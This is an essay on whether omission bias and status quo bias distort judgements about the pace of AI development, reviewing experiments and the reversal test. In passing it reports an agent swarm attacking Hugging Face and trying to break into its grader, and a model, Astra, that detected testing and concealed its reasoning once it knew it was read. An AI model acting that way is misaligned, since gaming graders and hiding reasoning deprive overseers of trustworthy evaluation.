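# Omission bias, status quo bias and the reversal test in judging the pace of AI development

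## The dispute over the pace of AI and the two biases it invokes

Omission bias and status quo bias could each distort a person's view on whether companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI) faster, slower or at the present pace. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, where nothing justifies the difference. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing state of affairs. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. The dispute over pace sharpened in 2026, when the heads of several large AI companies asked for slower progress and the president of the United States refused.

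Two versions of an invented case illustrate omission bias. In the first, a company launches an AI system that designs medicines, the system malfunctions, and 1,000 people die. In the second, the company holds the finished system back for another year of tests, and during that year 1,000 patients die of a disease the system would have cured. The company knows the odds equally well in both cases and wishes nobody harm. Experiments with similar choices suggest that many people would still blame the company more for the launch. If the cases differ only in whether the company acts or waits, and that difference cannot justify the extra blame, then the extra blame is an instance of omission bias. Some philosophers think the difference may justify the extra blame. The pattern also has a neutral name, omission-commission asymmetry, which leaves open whether it is an error.

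Patients who die during the delay die of their disease, and their families may never learn that a cure was close. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such a loss in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still calls for slower AI development in the essay. So a person can be well aware of the harm that delay causes and still favor delay, although one essay doesn't show how most people form their opinions.

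Omission bias does not always favour caution. For a legislator considering a law to slow AI, passing the law is the act and letting companies carry on is the omission. If she has the bias, she will blame herself more for cures that her law delays than for an accident that it would have prevented.

Status quo bias is a preference for whatever exists now because it exists now. Someone might prefer the company's usual year of testing to either six months or two years merely because a year is the custom. In judging AI as a whole, the bias could lead a person to favour the present rate of progress, or to favour a world without superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). These two preferences conflict if the present rate leads to superintelligence.

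### Three meanings of "pace"

People arguing about the pace of AI often conflate how fast capabilities advance, when superintelligence arrives, and how fast AI is deployed.

Amodei wants to reduce the rate at which AI capability advances, which is the strict meaning of "the pace of AI development". This rate has no agreed unit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, proposes perplexity as the most promising basis for a unit, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word of a text. A model that gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

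The date at which superintelligence arrives depends on the rate of AI progress and the distance left to cover. Suppose superintelligence is 30 points away on some scale and capability rises by 10 points a year. It then arrives in three years. If developers halve the rate for one year and then return to normal, it arrives in three and a half years. If they halve the rate permanently, it arrives in six. A company that stops work for six weeks and then resumes at its old rate delays its own arrival by six weeks, but the pause does not change the date for the world if a rival gets there first. Real progress may not follow a constant rate, though. Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

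The two biases tend to favour the same option when things stay the same unless somebody intervenes, because doing nothing then also preserves the status quo. But when AI progress speeds up by itself, a government that wants to keep the present rate has to act, perhaps by passing a law. A voter with status quo bias about the rate would welcome the law, while a voter with omission bias might object to it because of its side effects.

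The speed of deployment is how quickly people and firms put existing systems to use, and deployment can lag far behind capability. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a Stanford survey in which 88 per cent of organisations reported using AI in at least one business function in 2025. The use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, stayed in single digits across almost every function. The article also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that put generative AI at 5.7 per cent of total working hours by August 2025. These figures are about a year old and concern business in general, so they are of little use in estimating how many patients would be lost if frontier development slowed.

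How much a slowdown would harm the sick depends on how much present models could do for medicine without stronger ones. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the presenter Luisa Rodriguez observes that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and everyone could go on using the present ones, which she thinks could still transform science and medicine. If she is right, halting work on stronger models would forgo fewer cures than the story of the medicine company implies, but if the important cures need systems nobody has built, the story is accurate on this point. Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years does not settle the matter, because he does not separate what present models could do from what later ones would add.

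Deployment can also slow while capabilities keep advancing at the same rate. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also concentrates on deployment, proposing that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. But deployment and capability are not fully separate, because when a developer deploys a new model inside its own laboratory to do AI research, faster deployment makes capabilities advance faster.

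### The options under discussion in late 2026

By late 2026, politicians, developers and campaigners were weighing five broad options: speeding up, continuing as before, slowing down by agreement, pausing briefly before a training run or a release, and banning superintelligence.

Donald Trump, the US president, came close to asking for faster AI development. In November 2026, days after his party's losses in the midterm elections, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would refuse its riches, The Daily Beast reported in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*. Local opposition was growing at the time to data centres, the facilities where companies train and run AI. More data centres would allow larger training runs and wider use, so his policy would tend to speed up both the advance of AI and its deployment, but he did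 not say what pace he thought right.

Trump has been plainer about continuing without new limits. Two days after the heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown in September, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also said that the only safeguard the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" superintelligence, though he acknowledged that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) connects his position with a fear that rules would hold the United States back in its race with China.

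That fear is a reason based on consequences, and it would still apply if Trump had no attachment to the present pace. His government also interferes with the pace of some others. Days before the summit, it began to require data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain a licence before exporting advanced American-made chips to customers there. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, in Business Standard, describes the measure as an attempt to restrict China's access to computing power abroad.

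AI developers' own documents set out the proposal to slow down by agreement most fully. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies released the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later had more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

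The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down, but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also distinguishes preparing mechanisms for later from changing the pace now, though he would go somewhat further than the signatories. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace the rate of advance "at some point in the future", The Business Times reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Among the signatories, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines stressed the importance of common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence that someone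 wants AI development to slow today, and weaker evidence that a bias explains that wish.

In September, Amodei went beyond the letter and asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited the acceleration through recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. He conceded that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to twelve months through a network of hijacked computers. The case for urgency thus depends on a forecast, which a reader may doubt without thinking the incident trivial.

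His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others. He added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now, because researchers could study systems that already deceive and cheat. His argument therefore depends on people using the extra time well.

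The industry responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development. In China, the newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development and preserve American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in a newsletter commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Whatever its merits, an agreement has poor prospects if one of the two leading countries regards it as a weapon and the other regards it as a handicap.

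By the end of November both companies had made more detailed proposals. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would require developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. It wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Such thresholds restrict progress only where safeguards are lacking, so they could leave its pace unchanged for long periods. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law that would include risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

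A single company can nevertheless carry out a small pause, meaning a deliberate and time-limited halt, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. In the 80,000 Hours episode, Rodriguez describes a halt of a few weeks to the company's biggest training run, ordered after it found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic's measures became public on 30 November, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first large stage of training, from November to January at the earliest, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model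 before using it for research on later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the postponement. He rejects a pause in AI development as a whole, which does not contradict these steps.

A few more weeks of testing may add little if tests cannot show whether a model is safe, and Astra exposed this weakness of short pauses. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading. The testers informed OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. People who fear the system can treat these limits of testing as a reason for a longer delay, while people concerned about the patients waiting can treat them as a reason not to delay at all.

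The most restrictive proposals call for prohibition. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter in favour of prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. Nobody can predict when scientists might agree, so the prohibition has no fixed end and could last for decades. Alberto notes that in September 2026 some readers of Amodei's essay thought pacing was nowhere near enough and wanted to stop the technology entirely.

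People who agree on these facts can still disagree about the role of bias. Some think the wish for slower AI is a product of bias. They argue that people see the deaths a launch might cause, overlook the deaths that waiting allows, and prefer the world they already have. Others think the wish rests on the risks, and that someone free of both biases could share it after weighing a catastrophe against a delay. A third group denies that favouring omissions or existing things is an error. They hold that causing a death can be worse than failing to prevent one, and that people may have good reason to keep what they value even when a replacement would score higher.

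## What experiments show about omission bias and status quo bias

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied both biases mainly by giving people short fictional stories and changing one detail. To study omission bias, they keep the harm and the motive the same and change whether the person acts or stands by. To study status quo bias, they keep the options the same and change which one already exists. If people answer differently, their judgments are asymmetric. The asymmetry is an error only if the changed detail should not matter, and counting answers cannot determine that. Cushman and Young (2011) note that numerous studies have confirmed the asymmetry for harmful acts and omissions, and that philosophers discuss the same distinction as the doctrine of doing and allowing.

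### The tennis player and the allergic rival

John, a good club tennis player, is about to play a visiting professional, Ivan Lendl, in the final of a tournament. At dinner the night before, he remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the club's house dressing. If Ivan eats the dressing, he will probably be up half the night, and John might win. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing, and Ivan, who would otherwise have ordered the Italian, eats it and falls ill. In another, Ivan orders the house dressing himself and John says nothing, although a warning would have stopped him.

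Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave this story to 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students saw the endings side by side, rated John's morality in each from 0 (not immoral at all) to -100, and wrote down their reasons. Thirty-seven students (65%) rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and one rated it as worse. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or stays silent, and either way the police may charge the wrong driver. Here 39 students (68%) rated the silence as less bad and none rated it as worse. Among students who saw a difference, the gap averaged about 28 points and ranged from 1 to 70.

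One sensible reason for the difference is that silence may reveal a weaker intention. By recommending the dressing, John shows that he is willing to make his rival ill, whereas if he keeps quiet, he might not have been willing to go that far. To test this, the researchers gave 36 students a new ending in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of these students, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still thought the recommendation more immoral, and none thought the silence more immoral.

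The share of students who blamed the act more fell from about two thirds to under one third. Spranca and colleagues point out that they had also left out what happened to Ivan and changed the form of the question, so the fall has several possible causes. Much of the original asymmetry may still have come from reasonable guesses about John's motives. A split of ten to none among people who agreed about his motives is harder to explain this way.

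Of the 26 students who blamed the act more in the tennis story and answered the questions about causation clearly, 22 said that John did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their ratings. In a later experiment the researchers looked for the features that make an act seem more of a cause. They described a soldier who wants to avoid a dangerous mission and so prevents a radio message from arriving. In one ending he sees that the antenna points the wrong way and leaves it. In another his own body is blocking the antenna and he does not move. Both soldiers do nothing, but 14 of 27 students judged them differently, depending on whether the message would have arrived if the soldier had been absent. When both soldiers acted, blame was also lower if the message would have failed to arrive without the soldier. AI companies often say that a rival would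 build the same system if they stopped, and people who judge in this way would probably accept that as a partial excuse.

Spranca and colleagues regard this reasoning about causes as a mistake. They think the relevant question is whether another available option would have changed the outcome, and John had such an option in both endings. They acknowledge that they call the pattern a bias because they assume that no moral difference remains once intentions, knowledge and outcomes are equal. The assumption comes from philosophers such as Jonathan Bennett and Peter Singer, and the experiments did not test it. Someone who rejects it can accept all the paper's results and still deny that the students made a mistake.

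The researchers also tested cases where doing nothing is more dangerous than acting. In one, a patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a procedure would remove that danger but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. The 48 participants rated both options from the standpoint of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. Most favoured the procedure. From the doctor's standpoint, the procedure averaged 53 on a scale from -100 to 100, and doing nothing averaged -38. But in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%), people rated inaction higher despite its greater danger. When the researchers swapped the percentages, making the procedure more dangerous, people rated it above inaction in only 3 of 144 comparisons. When the odds are explicit and people are choosing for themselves or for someone in their care, few will accept extra risk just to avoid acting.

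These stories only loosely resemble a decision about the pace of AI. John wants his rival to fall ill, whereas a company that launches a medical system doesn't want to harm anyone. The brain damage case is closer, but it gives exact probabilities, which nobody has for superintelligence.

### Choosing whether to vaccinate

The vaccination experiments are closer to public policy, because a vaccine that saves many children may kill a few who would have lived. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease in everyone, but its side effects kill some children. The students gave the highest rate of deaths from side effects at which they thought the government should make the vaccine compulsory.

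Anyone who wanted only to minimise deaths would accept 9 vaccine deaths in 10,000, since that still saves one child. Only 9% of the students answered 9 or more, while about 57% answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine. Raising the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 a child made almost no difference, so the students were not simply objecting to the expense.

The researchers then asked the students to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. Now 47% accepted the maximum rate. Many students had therefore objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived, and several said so in their comments. A person can understand that the vaccine saves lives overall and still think it wrong to sacrifice some children for others. Ritov and Baron reply that when the victims are drawn at random, every child is more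 likely to survive if the government vaccinates, so each child would prefer the vaccine.

In another experiment, students decided whether to vaccinate an imaginary child of their own against a flu that killed 10 in 10,000. On average, they would accept a vaccine death rate of about 5.5 in 10,000. They gave similar answers about a law requiring vaccination for all children. They accepted more deaths, about 7 in 10,000, when the vaccinated children died because the vaccine had failed to protect them rather than from its side effects. The child dies in both cases, but the parent's decision to vaccinate causes the death only when the child dies from side effects.

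Ritov and Baron also tested the effect of missing information. They told students that a small group of children was especially vulnerable to the vaccine's side effects, that nobody could find out which children these were, and that the overall death rate was unchanged. The average death rate that students accepted for their own child fell from about 5.5 to about 4.4 in 10,000. When they described a group especially vulnerable to the flu instead, the answers did not change significantly. People treated the missing information as a reason against acting but not as a reason against failing to act, although they could not have used it in either case.

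A similar response could affect opinions about releasing AI models, since testers often cannot tell whether a model is safe. A person might count this uncertainty against a release while ignoring the uncertainty about how many patients a delay would harm. But the students could never learn which children were vulnerable, whereas developers who wait may learn more about a model. In that case, the missing information is a good reason to wait.

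The apparent size of the reluctance depends heavily on the question. In the last experiment, 40 participants read that a vaccine would kill 10 of every 100,000 children and filled in the number of flu deaths that would persuade them to vaccinate. Their average answer was 2,584, more than 250 times the number of deaths from the vaccine. People in the earlier experiment showed a far smaller bias, tolerating a vaccine about half as deadly as the flu. A few enormous answers can raise an average a great deal, so 2,584 probably overstates a typical parent's reluctance.

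Ritov and Baron say that most participants in their studies and in those of Spranca and colleagues showed no bias, but that a substantial minority can still influence policy. The first claim fits the brain damage case well but fits their own first experiment poorly, because about four in five of those students set a limit below 9 in 10,000. The students' explanations mostly concerned responsibility. One wrote that they would feel more responsible for a child who died of the vaccine than for an unvaccinated child who died, and added "sounds strange, I know".

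### The challenge to the vaccination studies

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute the usual reading of these results, that parents' reluctance to vaccinate shows a general preference for doing nothing. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarise their objections and those of other critics. Vaccination is a complicated moral and social question, and a parent with fixed beliefs about it may refuse to consider any option that might kill a child. Participants also had to balance one small probability against another, an unusual and difficult task. The critics think it would be simpler and more accurate to ask people whether they would vaccinate.

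The gap between the two vaccination averages supports the complaint about method. One way of asking suggests that people accept half the risk of the disease, and another suggests that they demand hundreds of times the benefit, so at least one method measures something besides people's attitude to omissions.

Early researchers usually showed each person both the harmful act and the harmful omission. Critics also objected that the asymmetry might disappear if each person judged only one, as people do in ordinary life. According to Jamison and colleagues, Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 that such a contrast would be interesting if real, but that they doubted the bias would disappear when people were aware of it. Baron and Ritov later defended showing both versions to the same people as a way to hold intention constant. Spranca and colleagues had given a similar reason in 1991, arguing that someone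 who reads only about the harmful act will probably infer a stronger wish to do harm.

People who see both endings may judge them differently because they think the researcher wants a difference, or may suppress a difference because they notice it. If each person sees only one ending, people given different endings may imagine different motives.

### Replication and the size of the asymmetry

Jamison and colleagues repeated the tennis and car accident stories in 2020 with 313 Americans recruited online. They published their plan before collecting data, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results. Each participant read only one ending of each story and answered questions to check that they had understood it. The asymmetry appeared again. People who read about the harmful act rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and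 the gap for responsibility was 0.40 to 0.53.

For these two stories, then, the critics were wrong to expect the pattern to disappear when each person sees only one ending. But participants also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more and had done more to cause it. They might have blamed the act more because they inferred a worse motive, which would not be an error if the inference was reasonable. The replication is good evidence that the asymmetry exists, but little evidence of how much would remain if everyone agreed about the motives.

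Regret showed the opposite pattern. In older studies, people usually expected someone to regret a bad result more if it came from acting. In the replication, participants expected slightly more regret from the person who had done nothing. Blame and regret do not always go together, so researchers cannot use one as a stand-in for the other.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 49 measured effects from 21 samples of participants in 13 articles in their meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. They too had published their plan in advance. The average effect was g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Here g is the difference between the average response to acts and the average response to omissions, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. It is zero if people treat acts and omissions alike.

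If people rate immorality on a 100-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.45 means that the average rating is about 11 points harsher for acts than for equally harmful omissions. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who judged an act will be harsher than a randomly chosen person who judged the omission about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no asymmetry. The 62 becomes 54 at the lower end of the interval and 71 at the upper end. By a common convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

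The asymmetry thus exists on average but is far from universal, and the two sets of ratings overlap a great deal. The review article *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) cites an earlier version of the meta-analysis as finding strong effects. An average of 0.45 with so wide an interval supports a more modest description.

Yeung and colleagues found larger effects for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Blaming a company for a disastrous AI launch is a judgement, but a voter's choice between a slower and a faster pace of development is a decision, so the evidence for an asymmetry is weaker there. Some tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones, indicated that it had inflated the average effect, but the asymmetry persisted after most corrections.

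Most of these experiments relied on invented stories. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) instead used a game played for money, with 580 participants in all. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which made another player, the victim, lose 120. Other players could then press a green button to restore the victim's money at their own expense. A bystander proposed fines for those who had pressed red and those who had refused to press green, and the victim accepted or rejected the proposal. Fining people also cost the bystander and the victim money.

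Players preferred to fine those who had caused the loss over those who had failed to undo it, even in a version where a single refusal was necessary for the harm and fining that person was the cheaper way to protect the group. But a substantial proportion fined both, and many said this was equally fair. Handfield and colleagues suggest that people may punish acts more because this is usually efficient. For example, one person drops litter on a beach, but everyone who walks past fails to pick it up.

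If that is the origin of the asymmetry, it is a sensible habit that can mislead. A court can fine the company behind a harmful AI launch, while the deaths that a delay allows may have thousands of contributors, including regulators, voters and rival companies. Blaming the launch more might then be a good rule for deterring companies even if it is a poor guide to which choice leads to more deaths.

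### Roles, and cases in which people prefer action

The asymmetry can weaken or reverse. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that people show the opposite bias under some conditions, such as when the decision maker is in a position of responsibility. For example, few people would excuse a lifeguard for letting a swimmer drown just because he did not cause the drowning.

Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, ran three experiments that varied the relationship between the person who caused or allowed a harm and the victim. They varied whether the two were friends or strangers, and whether one was the other's superior or equal. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) report that participants judged a harmful action much more blameworthy when a superior performed it than when an employee did.

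That result concerns only acts. If a superior were blamed more for acts but not for omissions, the gap in blame would widen. It narrows when the role also carries a duty to prevent harm, because omissions then breach that duty too. Yeung and colleagues found signs that role responsibility changes the size of the asymmetry, but only after adjusting for the small number of studies, and they consider their findings on such influences inconclusive.

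The people with the most control over the pace of AI all hold roles of this kind. A health minister has a duty to patients waiting for a cure, and a safety regulator has a duty to the public a dangerous system might harm. If the findings on roles apply to them, observers may blame a minister for a delay almost as much as for a disaster, or more. The results from students who judged a tennis player would then overstate the gap between blame for harmful acts and blame for harmful omissions in the cases that matter most for policy.

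Omission bias also depends on whether the outcome is the better or the worse of those possible. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that participants always judged an act worse than an omission when both led to the worse of two outcomes. When both led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. Spranca and colleagues had seen something similar with a story about a mechanic who could switch a runaway train between a track with two men on it and a track with three. Of 32 participants, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards three men than to leave it heading for three. When only two men ended up in danger, ten participants ranked the switch higher and nine ranked the inaction higher.

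People may therefore give extra credit for acts that help as well as extra blame for acts that harm. For example, someone who expects AI to cure diseases might admire a company that launches early more than the evidence warrants, while someone who expects an accident might condemn the same company too harshly.

What people regard as normal may explain many of these reversals. Feldman and colleagues build their review on norm theory, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's proposal that people react more strongly to a bad result when it follows something unusual. Doing nothing is often the usual course, so a harmful act stands out. But if people expect action, inaction stands out. The review describes experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues in which an earlier loss had given the decision maker a reason to change something. The usual tendency to attach more regret to action than to inaction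 then weakened, and sometimes reversed.

After a serious AI accident, a government would be in a similar position. Voters might expect it to act, and might regret inaction more than a clumsy intervention. Nobody has established that opinions about AI follow this pattern, but the experiments don't justify assuming that the public always prefers inaction.

### Status quo bias, and how it differs from omission bias

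The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in a 1988 paper. In one of their experiments, people imagined inheriting money and chose among several investments. Some read that they had inherited cash, and others that a large part of the inheritance was already in one of the investments. People chose an investment more often when the money was already in it.

A survey of California electricity customers by Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo gave a similar result. One group of customers had more reliable service than the other. When the researchers offered both groups several combinations of reliability and price, 60.2% of the group with more reliable service and 58.3% of the other group preferred the service level they already had. Under 6% of each group chose the other group's level.

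If the two groups had similar needs, it is unlikely that each already had the service that suited it best. An attachment to the existing service is therefore a plausible explanation, though not the only one. Households with frequent power cuts may have bought lamps and gas stoves, and would then gain less from paying for better service. In that case they had a good reason to keep the service they had, and their choice would not show a bias.

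Samuelson and Zeckhauser described status quo bias as a tendency towards "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, observe that this description combines two claims: people may prefer the current state of affairs, or they may be reluctant to take an action that changes it. Most studies could not distinguish the two because keeping the status quo meant doing nothing. Ritov and Baron therefore wrote stories in which things would change unless somebody acted.

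In one of these stories, Frank's investment manager asks whether he objects to moving his money from company B to company A. Frank does not object and loses by the move. Henry gets a similar question, objects, and loses by keeping his existing shares. Frank's situation changed although he did nothing, while Henry acted to keep his situation the same. If change is what makes a loss painful, Frank should feel worse. Twenty students read this story and four others with the same structure, and ranked how bad each person would feel. Fourteen of them expected the person in Henry's position to feel worse in most of the stories, and four expected the reverse. Most of the students seemed to think that acting adds more to the pain of a loss than undergoing a change does.

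The researchers then had 50 participants choose between pairs of options for student loans, library rules, bank accounts, restaurant vouchers and medical insurance. They varied separately which option was the existing one and which one would result from doing nothing. When participants changed their choice between two versions that differed only in what inaction would bring about, 72% of the changes favoured inaction. When the versions differed only in which option was the existing one, 51% of the changes favoured the existing one, about what chance would produce.

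Participants switched in only about a quarter of the comparisons, so usually neither factor changed their choice. The status quo still had some effect when participants had to press a key for either option, with 62% of the changes favouring the existing one. The paper's abstract describes the observed status quo bias as "at least partly" a bias towards omissions, which fits the data better than a claim that status quo bias does not exist.

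A third experiment pitted omission bias against status quo bias by telling 25 participants that their present option would change to another unless they objected. When participants had earlier preferred the present option, they failed to object 27% of the time, which omission bias could explain. When they had earlier preferred the new option, they objected 10% of the time, which status quo bias could explain. Omission bias therefore again appeared stronger, though in most cases participants' choices matched their earlier preferences.

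The participants in these experiments made imaginary choices about things to which they had no attachment. Ritov and Baron acknowledge that familiarity might matter more where people have had a chance to get used to what they have. This matters for AI because a person who has lived all her life in a world without superintelligence may be deeply attached to it, whereas the present rate of AI progress is recent and few people have a sense of it as a number. The experiments suggest that people would have little attachment to the rate itself, but they hardly test attachment to a way of life.

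The experiments also suggest that a critic who finds both omission bias and status quo bias in someone's opposition to a new AI system may be counting one reluctance to act twice.

Researchers disagree about why people stay with what they have. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Any change brings some losses and some gains, so a person who weighs losses more heavily will reject many even trades. Ritov and Baron think their results can fit this account if people measure losses from the result of doing nothing instead of from the current state. In 2006 David Gal proposed inertia as a rival explanation. He argued that people with no clear preference between two options stay with what they have because they need a reason to change but no reason to stay. This explanation doesn't require losses to weigh more than gains.

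The two explanations suggest different remedies. If inertia is the cause, people may change their minds once someone gives them a definite reason or requires them to choose, because they were never much attached to the existing option. If loss aversion is the cause, they may keep resisting even after thinking about the choice, since each loss still looks larger to them than the matching gain. Neither explanation by itself makes the preference irrational, because inertia can save effort when the options are nearly equal, and a loss may really hurt more than an equal gain pleases. The California figures don't show which explanation is right, because both predict that most customers will keep the service they have.

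### Omission bias in AI advisers

Language models that advise people can show a similar pattern. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend could end the suffering of a badly injured deer by killing it. One version asks whether you will tell the friend to do it, and the other says that the friend is about to do it and asks whether you will stop him. A model that answers no to both lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, which the researchers count as omission bias. The rate ran from 6% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small version of Google's Gemma 3, and within each family of models the larger one had the lower rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash more often leaned the other way, choosing to act in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. An earlier study by Cheung and colleagues (2025),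 which *OMIT the Action* extends, found a stronger omission bias in models than in people, but it used only 13 pairs of stories. The new study's rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only those on which simulated advocates of different moral theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% for these dilemmas, compared with about 17% for all 657 usable ones. Inaction also always corresponded to the answer "no", so a model that merely tends to say no would look biased towards omissions. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the test does not show how current systems would advise a minister on the pace of AI. Still, the models' inconsistency is easier to call an error than a human preference for omissions is, unless the model can give a reason why the deer's fate should depend on whether the friend was already going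 to act.

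## How the reversal test and the double reversal test work

Psychologists who study status quo bias cannot vary the status quo when they ask whether humanity would be better off if everyone were more intelligent, because people already know roughly how intelligent humans are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose two thought experiments for such questions, the reversal test and the longer double reversal test.

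Bostrom and Ord's main example is a cheap, medically safe genetic treatment that raises human intelligence. They ask whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can predict how a society of more intelligent people would develop, and someone who could might still not know whether to call the result good. People therefore fall back on intuition. Bostrom and Ord think that removing a bias from those intuitions can sometimes improve a judgement more than gathering further facts can.

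Opponents of such treatments have worried, among other things, that more intelligent people might grow bored sooner, invent deadlier weapons or oppress those who had not been treated. Søren Holm, in a 1994 essay that Bostrom and Ord quote, doubted that an improvement would benefit anyone if everyone had it, and asked what status Eton and Oxford would have if everyone could go there. Supporters find such doubts puzzling, since almost everyone approves of education, which also makes people think better. Supporters may suspect opponents of a bias against new things, but opponents can accuse supporters of the opposite bias.

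Fondness for existing things is not always a bias. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, then let everyone swap. About 90% kept what they had, although by chance about half should have received the gift they liked less. The students may have grown fond of their gifts. But someone judging whether a policy is good for society cannot defend her verdict by saying that she likes things as they are. She must still count other people's attachments, because their distress at a change is one of its consequences.

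### The reversal test

The reversal test applies to someone who thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would have bad overall consequences. She then considers a change in the opposite direction. If she thinks that this would also be bad, she has to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If she cannot, Bostrom and Ord say, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

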